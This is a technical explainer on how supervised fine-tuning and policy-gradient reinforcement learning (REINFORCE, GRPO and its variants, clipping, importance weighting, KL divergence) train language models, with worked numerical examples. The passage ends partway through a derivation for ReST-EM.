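# Policy-gradient reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's targets: weights, signs and stability

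## Background: training a language model on weighted answers

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of writing. They then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems, a stage called post-training that relies largely on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers supply answers and make the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something outside the model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and usually the low-scoring ones less likely.

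Modern language models go through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes how the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was trained: fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, then reinforcement learning again.

The two methods update a model's parameters with nearly the same formula, although people usually describe them in different terms. They differ in the numbers that go into the formula.

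### The model as a policy

Given a prompt x, a language model produces an answer y one token at a time. At each position it has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the complete answer is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Training uses the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum over tokens.

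In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. In the textbook case, an agent acts many times, each action changes its situation, and the return is the total reward it collects. Lambert explains that language model training usually uses a simpler version, in which the whole answer counts as one action and the episode ends there. The return is then a single number, for instance 1 if a checker finds the answer correct and 0 if not.

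### One formula for both methods

Take N answers to a prompt and give each a weight w. Both methods move the model's parameters in the direction

w₁ ∇log π(y₁ | x) + w₂ ∇log π(y₂ | x) + … + w_N ∇log π(y_N | x)

Here y₁ is the first whole answer, not the first token. The gradient ∇ of an answer's log-probability is the direction in parameter space in which that log-probability rises fastest. A positive weight moves the parameters in that direction, a negative weight moves them in the opposite direction, and an answer with weight zero has no effect.

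In supervised fine-tuning, every answer has weight 1, because the loss is minus the log-probability of the supplied answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the reinforcement learning method GRPO, writes fine-tuning and five other methods in this weighted form and calls the weight a "gradient coefficient". *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) has a longer table, which lists fine-tuning as a policy-gradient method whose advantage (the return minus a baseline) is always 1. Implementations add details, such as dividing by the length of the answer or ignoring some tokens, but keep the same basic form.

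### What a weight does to one token

The effect of a weight is easiest to see at a single position. The network outputs a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, its logit z, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities: p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). For a sampled token a, then,

log p_a = z_a − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Differentiating with respect to z_j gives 1 − p_j if j is the sampled token and −p_j otherwise. Over the whole vocabulary, the gradient is the sampled token's one-hot vector (1 in that token's position, 0 elsewhere) minus the vector of the model's probabilities.

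Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, spells out what follows. With weight w and step size η, the sampled token's logit changes by ηw(1 − p_a) and every other logit by −ηwp_j. The changes sum to zero. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model samples B, and the step size is 1 (far larger than in practice, so that the effect is visible):

| Token | Probability before | Logit change, w = +1 | Probability after | Logit change, w = −1 | Probability after |
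|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.32 | +0.60 | 0.81 |
| B (sampled) | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.59 | −0.70 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 | +0.10 | 0.08 |

The positive weight makes its token more probable, as expected. The negative weight on B raises C's logit, but C still becomes less probable because A's logit rises by more and the probabilities must sum to one. A, which was already the most probable token, gains all the probability that B loses and some of C's. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse the less probable the pushed-down token was to begin with.

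The sign of the weight also changes the effect of repeated updates. As p_B approaches 1 under repeated upward pushes, the factor (1 − p_B) shrinks towards zero, and so do the steps. Repeatedly pushing B down moves that factor towards 1, so the steps get larger, and nothing in the formula stops them.

All this describes only the direct effect on the logits at one position. A real network computes its logits from parameters shared across positions, so an update for one token also affects others. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) prove that a non-negative weight can strengthen or weaken the push towards a demonstrated token but can never reverse it. They similarly caution that this result concerns one component of the loss and is not an impossibility theorem for the whole network.

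### Who wrote the answers

Training is on-policy when the current model wrote the answers it trains on, and off-policy when an older version, a different model or a person wrote them. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is off-policy because it uses a fixed set of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning is on-policy in principle, but Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that it rarely is in practice. Many systems generate answers in a separate process alongside training, and the model has already changed by the time an answer arrives. Developers also like to reuse answers, since generating them takes a lot of compute.

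The importance ratio is an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the distribution that generated it. The ratio equals 1 on strictly on-policy data. Multiplying an answer's weight by this ratio corrects, on average, for sampling the answer from a distribution other than the current model's.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Supervised training can aim at a whole distribution over answers, the target q, instead of a single answer. The usual measure of how far the model π is from it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

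forward KL = Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / π(y) ]

reverse KL = Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / q(y) ]

Forward KL averages over answers from the target, and reverse KL averages over answers from the model. Forward KL becomes infinite if the target gives an answer some probability and the model gives it none, so minimising it forces the model to keep some probability wherever the target has any. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the mass-covering property. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the model gives probability to an answer the target excludes, but leaving out part of the target adds only a finite penalty. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because a model can do fairly well on it by settling on one mode, or peak, of the target distribution.

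Both directions are zero when the model equals the target and only then, so the choice matters when the model cannot match the target or has not got there yet. Take a target that gives three answers probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and two models that fit it badly:

| Model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| On one peak: 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

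The spread-out model fits the target much better under forward KL, even though a third of the time it gives an answer that the target almost rules out. The one-peak model fits slightly better under reverse KL, but it almost never gives an answer that should appear half the time.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) matches each training method to a direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning on answers from a target minimises the forward KL, because the loss equals the forward KL plus the target's entropy, which is constant. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model minimises a reverse KL. Its target is the starting model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, then rescaled to sum to one.

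### Three questions to keep apart

Where the weights come from, whether they can be negative, and who wrote the answers can all vary separately, but discussions of "SFT versus RL" tend to group them together. *DeepSeekMath* compares methods that combine them differently. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on the sampled answers that a checker marks correct. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

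| Method | Source of the weights | Negative weights? | Author of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed at 1 | No | People or another model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Correctness rule | No | The model before this training |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Correctness rule | No | The current model |
| DPO | Correctness rule, by pairs | Yes | The model before this training |
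| GRPO | Learned reward model | Yes | The current model |

The two versions of rejection sampling differ only in which model writes the answers. In tests of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, they performed about equally early in training, but the online version did clearly better later, once the current model had diverged from the one that wrote the fixed set. So which model writes the answers matters even when nothing else changes. GRPO beat online rejection sampling, but it both penalises wrong answers and uses a learned score to set the size of each weight, so the gain could come from either difference.

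Besides an external reward, the weights can come from a teacher, meaning any distribution that the model is trained towards, or from the model's own confidence, with no check on whether the answers are right.

### What "stable" can mean

The word "stable" covers at least five properties in this literature, and a method can have one without the others.

Whether the training objective has a finite optimum depends on the signs of the weights. The log-probability of an answer cannot exceed zero, so training can gain only a limited amount by raising it. But as an answer's probability approaches zero, its log-probability goes to minus infinity, so an objective that subtracts the log-probabilities of a fixed set of bad answers can keep improving without limit.

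Gradient noise is a separate issue. Each training step estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, and an estimate that is right on average can still be too noisy for individual steps to be useful. Importance ratios are the standard example. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so if each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the answer has a ratio of about 145 and dominates the batch. Le Roux and colleagues classify the fully corrected update as bounded but noisy and slow, and supervised fine-tuning on correct answers as bounded, low-noise and fast, but unable to learn from wrong answers.

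Training on weighted answers can also make a model stop writing sensible text. The same team trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems with rewards of +1 and −1, reusing answers from the starting model without any correction. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's output was degenerate and lacked even the phrase that should introduce the final answer.

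A model can also lose variety while still writing good text. The usual measure of variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its own correct answers. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, pass@1 rose from 63.2 to 74.1 per cent, but pass@256 fell from 96.9 to 91.2 per cent, so there were more problems that the model could not solve in 256 tries. All the weights here were positive, so a finite optimum does not prevent this loss of variety.

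The last property is how well a model retains earlier abilities. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks other than the one being trained. Across Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain on the target task. This seems backwards at first, because supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, which is mass-covering and so should better preserve old behaviour.

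Part of the answer is that covering protects only what the target contains. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for a model made of one "old" and one "new" bell curve, minimising forward KL on new data alone drives the old curve's weight to zero. The shape of the starting model matters too. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a model with a single peak forgot slightly less under forward KL: its overlap with the old task fell by 0.64, against 0.70 under reverse KL. With two peaks, which is probably closer to a real language model, forward KL reduced the overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved one peak onto the new task and left the peak on the old task largely in place.

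Their experiments on real models suggest that the source of the training answers causes the difference in forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most settings. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which uses only positive weights, forgot substantially less when they wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

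## Policy gradients: weights from external rewards

Write R(y) for the return of an answer y. The aim is to raise the average return of the model's own answers. For one prompt x, that average is

J = Σ π(y | x) R(y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer. Only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient of J is Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x). Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible answers, and it is not yet an average that samples could estimate. But the derivative of a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π / π, lets us replace ∇π with π ∇log π:

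∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

E stands for the average over answers sampled from the model. We can estimate this average by sampling some answers, multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its return, and averaging the results. This is the general weighted update with the return as the weight. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The formula contains no derivative of R, so the checker can be anything that outputs a number, such as a set of software tests or an answer key.

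When the return is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, no weight is negative. Wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient, so the update is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Subtracting a positive baseline from the returns gives wrong answers negative weights.

### Why a baseline changes the signs but not the average

Subtract the same number b from every return. This adds the term −b E[∇log π(y | x)] to the expected gradient, and that term is zero:

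E[∇log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so their gradients sum to zero. The baseline b can differ between prompts, but it must not depend on the answer whose return it adjusts, because then b could not be factored out of the sum. The proof also requires the answers to be sampled from the current model. If they come from an older model, the terms no longer cancel, and the baseline changes the training objective.

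The reason to subtract a baseline is noise. Take a toy model with one adjustable number, the logit of giving the correct answer, and let it answer correctly a quarter of the time. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Multiplying by the return minus the baseline gives these updates to the logit:

| Baseline | Update after a correct answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average update | Variance |
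|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 (the mean return) | +0.5625 | +0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | +0.1875 | +0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

The average is the same in every row. Without a baseline, the model learns only in the quarter of cases where its answer is right. With a baseline, it also learns from wrong answers, because they have negative weights and lowering their probability makes the correct answer more likely.

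The least noisy baseline is the average return with each answer weighted by the squared length of its gradient, a general formula that Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) restate in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. It equals the ordinary mean only if right and wrong answers have equally long gradients. In the toy model, a correct answer's gradient is three times as long as a wrong one's, so the best baseline is well above the mean. In real language models, it tends to be slightly below the mean, because wrong answers are often longer and contain less probable tokens, which makes their gradients larger. The difference is usually small. Decugis and colleagues calculate that using the mean adds at most about 10 per cent to the mean squared size of the update, as long as neither kind of answer has more than about 1.86 times the squared gradient length of the other.

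The remaining problem is to estimate the mean return for a prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. GRPO has no critic and instead estimates the mean from several sampled answers to the same prompt.

### GRPO on a batch of four answers

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and the checker marks only the first correct. The returns are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. GRPO subtracts this mean from each return and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the other three. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433.

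| Answer | Return | Return minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The last column holds the advantages. (Code that divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives +1.5 and −0.5.) The advantages sum to zero, so the three wrong answers together get as much negative weight as the correct answer gets positive weight. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

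The group mean includes the answer's own return, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer. This is harmless because subtracting the group mean from an answer's return gives the same result as subtracting the mean return of the other answers and then multiplying by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) points out that the learning rate can absorb this constant factor, which is 3/4 for a group of four.

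The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens then gets a weight of −0.0058, while each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.00058. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, this introduces a length bias in which long bad answers are penalized too little.

If all the returns in a group are equal, they all equal the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so code usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A group of four answers that are all wrong or all correct therefore gives no gradient. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. When p is 0.01, 92 per cent of groups of eight give no gradient, compared with 28 per cent of groups of 128.

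Microsoft AI (2026) used groups of 128 answers per prompt to train its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. To save compute, the system first samples 16 answers and drops the prompt unless between 5 and 80 per cent of them succeed. It then completes the group and keeps it only if its success rate is between 10 and 80 per cent. So the hardest prompts do not contribute to training, even with groups this large.

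### Which prompts get the most weight

When returns are 0 or 1, the weights depend only on the prompt's solve rate p. Without division by the standard deviation, each correct answer has weight 1 − p and each wrong answer has weight −p. Correct answers make up a share p of the group and wrong answers a share 1 − p, so the total positive weight and the total negative weight, each divided by the group size, both have magnitude p(1 − p).

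The variance of a 0-or-1 return is also p(1 − p), so the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it turns each of the two totals into √(p(1 − p)).

| Solve rate | Total on each side, no division | Total on each side, with division | Weight of one correct answer, with division | Weight of one wrong answer, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | +9.95 | −0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
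| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | +0.10 | −9.95 |

Prompts that the model solves about half the time get the most weight under both rules, but the division makes the weights less unequal across prompts. Without the division, a prompt with a solve rate of 0.01 gets 4 per cent of the weight of a half-solved prompt. With it, the figure is 20 per cent. The division also puts very large weights on rare outcomes. A single failure on a prompt that the model nearly always solves counts almost ten times as much as a failure on a half-solved one.

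The division changes the objective as well. Without it, the expected update for a prompt is ∇p, so training maximises the average solve rate. Dividing changes the update to ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Decugis and colleagues place many other methods on the same scale. One, MaxRL, divides by the solve rate itself, which amounts to maximising log p and gives hard prompts much more weight.

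The same team's experiments on favouring hard prompts gave mixed results. They compared GRPO without the division against a version whose total weight, p(1 − p)², peaks at a solve rate of one third. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, the second version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 37.4 to 40.3 per cent and its pass@100 from 62.5 to 66.0 per cent. They attribute the gain to the training set, in which most problems were hard. The first version favours half-solved prompts, so it improved the easier problems fastest and left the hard ones behind.

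With a 32-billion-parameter model, though, the advantage disappeared. The second version scored 61.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench against 62.0, and 41.2 per cent against 58.4 on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. Neither model saw AIME problems during reinforcement learning, so that gap reflects how well the training transfers, but it is large enough that a fixed preference for harder prompts is not a safe default.

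All these rules give successes and failures equal total weight. Some methods deliberately make the two sides unequal.

### One return for thousands of tokens

Even with a good baseline, the estimate is noisy. An answer's gradient is a sum of token gradients, all multiplied by the same advantage, even though most of the tokens don't affect whether the answer is right. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls this shared advantage a key limitation of GRPO.

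Suppose the model opens half of its answers with "First" and half with "So", and the choice doesn't affect correctness. If the correct answer in the batch above opens with "First", that opening gets a weight of +1.73 from the correct answer and −0.58 from each wrong answer that also uses it. These weights cancel only if all four answers open with "First", which happens one time in eight. Otherwise, the update makes "First" more likely even though it doesn't improve the answers.

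The next correct answer may open with "So", and its update will then make "First" less likely. "First" is as common in correct answers as in wrong ones, so these effects average to zero over many batches. Within any one batch they add noise to the gradient, and a long answer has thousands of such choices. Each token's gradient averages zero given the text before it (the baseline proof applied to a single position), so gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and their squared lengths add up on average. The squared length of an answer's gradient therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but a right-or-wrong check supplies at most one bit of information per answer, however long the answer is.

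One remedy is to average over more answers, which is another reason to use large groups. The alternative is to estimate separately how good each part of an answer was, as PPO's critic does. This requires a second network, and the critic's mistakes become errors in the weights.

### Reusing answers: importance ratios and clipping

Reusing answers usually means taking several gradient steps on the same batch. Microsoft AI takes five steps before it updates the copy of the model that generates the answers, and discards any answer more than 40 steps old. After the first step, the model differs from the one that generated the batch, so the derivation of REINFORCE no longer applies exactly.

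PPO handles this with a separate importance ratio r for each token, and GRPO takes over the same device. For a token with advantage A, the objective is the smaller of two quantities:

min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function replaces r with the nearest end of the interval if r lies outside it. Since the gradient of r is r ∇log π, the token's weight is rA when the first quantity is the smaller one. When the clipped quantity is smaller, it is a constant and its gradient is zero. With ε = 0.2, this gives:

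| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | rA | rA | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | rA | rA |

So the gradient becomes zero once a good token's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, or a bad token's has fallen by more than 20 per cent. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains so that training can correct it.

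In the bottom right cell, the ratio has no upper limit. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05, its ratio is 50, and an advantage of −0.58 becomes a weight of −29. Microsoft AI found that the unclipped cases sometimes caused catastrophic spikes in gradient size. To prevent them, it added a second clip at a ratio of 50, which applies whatever the sign of the advantage.

Clipping removes a token's gradient, but the token's ratio can still leave the interval because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) makes this point and also shows that clipping weakens the guarantee about baselines. Subtracting a baseline can make a positive weight negative, and the sign determines which end of the interval applies, so with clipping the baseline can change the objective itself and possibly its optimum.

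On the first step after sampling, every ratio should be 1, so clipping should have no effect. But developers often generate answers with one program and train with another. Hugging Face explains that the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, which makes the training slightly off-policy from the start. By default, Hugging Face's library corrects for this with another importance ratio, which it truncates to limit noise.

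Some developers have trained successfully with neither ratios nor clipping. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) tested one such method, GPG, in two runs on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Both runs collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps, but a strong enough KL penalty stabilised the training. Leaving out both safeguards is therefore risky in at least some settings, though two runs on one task do not overturn GPG's earlier successes.

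### Which variants are standard in 2026

GRPO is the most common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, according to Wolfe, in *GRPO++*. Few developers still run it exactly as *DeepSeekMath* described it in 2024, however. That version had a symmetric clipping interval, the division by the standard deviation, the division by answer length and a KL penalty. Later variants change these parts one or two at a time:

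| Variant | Main changes to GRPO |
|---|---|
| DAPO | Higher upper clipping limit; skips groups with equal returns; counts every token equally; penalises overlong answers |
| Dr. GRPO | No division by the standard deviation; divides by a constant instead of the answer's length |
| GSPO | One importance ratio and one clip for the whole answer |
| CISPO | Caps the importance ratio but keeps every token's gradient |
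| SAPO | Fades the gradient out smoothly instead of cutting it off, and faster for negative advantages |

DAPO's higher upper limit matters most for unlikely tokens. With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient becomes zero, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. A symmetric interval therefore makes it hard for new behaviour to spread. Microsoft AI starts with a much wider interval, from 0.4 to 2.5, and adjusts the upper limit during training, raising it to as much as 5 if the model's entropy (a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are) falls below a target.

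CISPO addresses a different side effect of clipping, which is that PPO can remove a token with an extreme ratio from the update altogether. *DISPO* (2026) notes that CISPO limits such a token's weight but never removes it.

Two of these changes are now close to standard. Hugging Face leaves out the KL penalty by default and describes this as common practice. Its library also counts all tokens equally by default, as DAPO does, and the reference page *grpo trainer* labels the original division by answer length "not recommended".

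Developers still disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The Hugging Face library and Microsoft AI do. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, does not, and neither does *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which cites "recent practice". The division determines how much very hard and very easy prompts count, so the best choice probably depends on the mix of prompts.

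Published comparisons do not establish a best variant either. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with each of three variants and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. DAPO scored 45.2, GSPO 44.3 and CISPO 42.4, and the order was the same on a second benchmark. But the gaps are small, only one model was tested, and the tasks have no single correct answer to check against.

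For very long tasks, some developers have gone back to using a critic. The Chinese company Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2, which works on long coding and research tasks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that the attempts were so long that the team had to split them into pieces, which it could not easily average within a group. A critic can judge each attempt without a group.

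## Fitting a teacher's target: positive weights that sum to one

Policy-gradient methods start from a return for each answer. The alternative is to start from a target distribution over answers and train the model to fit it. The target can come from a larger model, a filter, or the same returns that reinforcement learning uses.

### Maximum likelihood on the target's samples

Write q for the target, and leave out the prompt for brevity. The forward KL divergence splits into two sums:

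forward KL = Σ q(y) log q(y) − Σ q(y) log π(y)

Only the sum containing π depends on the model. Minimising forward KL therefore means maximising Σ q(y) log π(y), the average log-probability that the model gives to answers drawn from the target. The parameters move in the direction

Σ q(y) ∇log π(y) = E_q[ ∇log π(y) ]

Drawing N answers from the target and giving each a weight of 1/N gives an estimate of this average. Supervised fine-tuning does this when it maximizes the likelihood of the target's samples. If the target is a larger model, training needs only its answers, not its probabilities.

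At a single token position, the logit gradient is the sampled token's one-hot vector minus the model's probabilities p. When tokens are sampled from the target's probabilities q, this gradient averages to q − p. If the target gives three tokens probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average logit changes are proportional to −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The first token becomes less probable, even though no weight is negative, because the model gave it more probability than the target does. The average change is zero once p equals q.

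Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, use the same identity in reverse. They subtract the logit gradient of any differentiable token-level loss from p to get the target that the loss implies at that point in training. For ordinary fine-tuning on a demonstration, the target is one-hot, so the demonstrated token counts as the only acceptable one.

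### When the target can be scored but not sampled

Often we can compute a score s(y) that is proportional to q(y), but we cannot draw answers from q. Write q(y) = s(y)/Z, where Z is the sum of the scores over all possible answers. Nobody can compute Z directly, because there are too many answers. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from another distribution μ and correcting for the difference:

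E_q[f] = Σ μ(y) · (q(y)/μ(y)) · f(y) = E_μ[ (s/μ) f ] / Z

Here f is whatever we want to average, in this case ∇log π. The correction works only if μ gives some probability to every answer that q does. The constant Z is itself an average over μ, since E_μ[s/μ] = Σ s(y) = Z. The same N answers can therefore estimate both the numerator and the denominator. With wᵢ = s(yᵢ)/μ(yᵢ), dividing one estimate by the other gives each answer the weight

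Wᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

These are self-normalised importance weights. A constant that multiplies every score appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so Z doesn't have to be known. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) contrasts the self-normalised estimator with the plain one, which is unbiased but requires Z.

The price is a bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. The target gives each a probability of one half, but the sampling distribution produces A only a fifth of the time. A should get half of the weight on average. What it actually gets depends on N:

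| Answers per batch | Average total weight on A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

A single answer always has weight 1, whatever its score, so the correction has no effect. In larger batches, an answer that the target favours still enlarges the total by which its own weight is divided. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a paper on quantum computing, derives an approximation for the bias:

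bias ≈ E_μ[ (q/μ)² (F − f) ] / N

where F is the true average of f under the target. In the example, this is −0.47/N. For N = 16 it gives −0.029, close to the exact −0.030. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) proves that 1/N is the exact order of the bias under stated conditions.

Statisticians usually ignore this bias. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) gives the standard reason, which is that the squared bias shrinks as 1/N² while the variance shrinks only as 1/N. That argument is weaker for training, which takes hundreds of steps with small batches, because noise partly averages out over the steps but a bias in the same direction does not. If the current model generates the answers, though, the bias disappears once the model matches the target, because every weight is then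 exactly 1/N. The bias then slows training but doesn't change the end point. When the bias matters, Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, reduce it by reusing the same samples and weights, with about the same amount of computation.

### The batch of four again

Return to the four answers from the GRPO example, of which only the first was correct. Suppose a teacher scores them, and the log-ratios log s(y) − log μ(y) are 0, −1, −1 and −2. To get the weights, exponentiate the log-ratios and divide by their sum, 1.87:

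| Answer | Log-ratio | Exponential | Normalised weight | GRPO advantage, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 | +1.73 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.58 |

Log-ratios of 100, 99, 99 and 98 would give the same weights. The teacher's scores don't depend on the checker, so the correct answer scores highest here only by assumption. The weights on the wrong answers also differ, whereas a right-or-wrong return makes them equal.

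The effective sample size (ESS) summarises how evenly the weights are spread:

ESS = 1 / (W₁² + W₂² + … + W_N²)

For this batch the ESS is 1/(0.286 + 0.039 + 0.039 + 0.005) ≈ 2.7, so the four weighted answers are equivalent to about 2.7 equally weighted ones. The ESS is N when all weights are equal and 1 when one answer has all the weight. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharpen Without Search* that for large N the ratio ESS/N also measures the distance between the target and the sampling distribution. The ratio approaches 1/Σ(q²/μ), which equals exp(−D₂), where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. In the two-answer example above, this limit is 0.64.

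A high ESS does not guarantee a good batch. The 2016 paper on discrepancy measures points out that the formula depends only on the weights, not on the samples themselves. Four identical answers would have an ESS of 4. So would four equally poor answers that missed everything the target favours, because normalising removes the information that all four scores were low.

### Keeping only correct answers

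The simplest way to build a target from returns is to take the model's own distribution, delete the wrong answers and rescale the rest. With returns of 1 and 0, the target is

q(y) = π_old(y) R(y) / p

where π_old is the model that writes the answers and p is its solve rate. The importance weight of each sampled answer is proportional to its return, so the correct answers share the weight equally and the wrong ones get none. The batch above gets weights 1, 0, 0 and 0 and has an ESS of 1. If no answer is correct, every weight is zero divided by zero, and the prompt has to be dropped.

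Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this filter in *STaR* to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason. The model wrote a chain of reasoning for each question, and they fine-tuned it on the chains that ended in the correct answer. They then repeated the process with the improved model writing the chains, but started each fine-tuning run from the original model to limit overfitting.

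The loop stalled when the model stopped solving new problems, because failed problems contributed nothing to training. The team therefore showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. This extends the target to answers that the model would rarely have produced by itself. Trained with these hints, GPT-J scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, close to the 73.0 per cent of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. However, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in preliminary tests such hints led to many more solutions that had faulty reasoning but a correct final answer. Checking only the final answer cannot catch these solutions.

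Singh and colleagues' own method, ReST-EM, samples many answers per problem, filters them and fine-tunes the base model, usually for a few rounds. They derive it from expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method that alternates between choosing a target and fitting it. With 0-or-1 returns, the argument is short. For any target q that contains only correct answers,

log p ≥ −Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / π(y) ]

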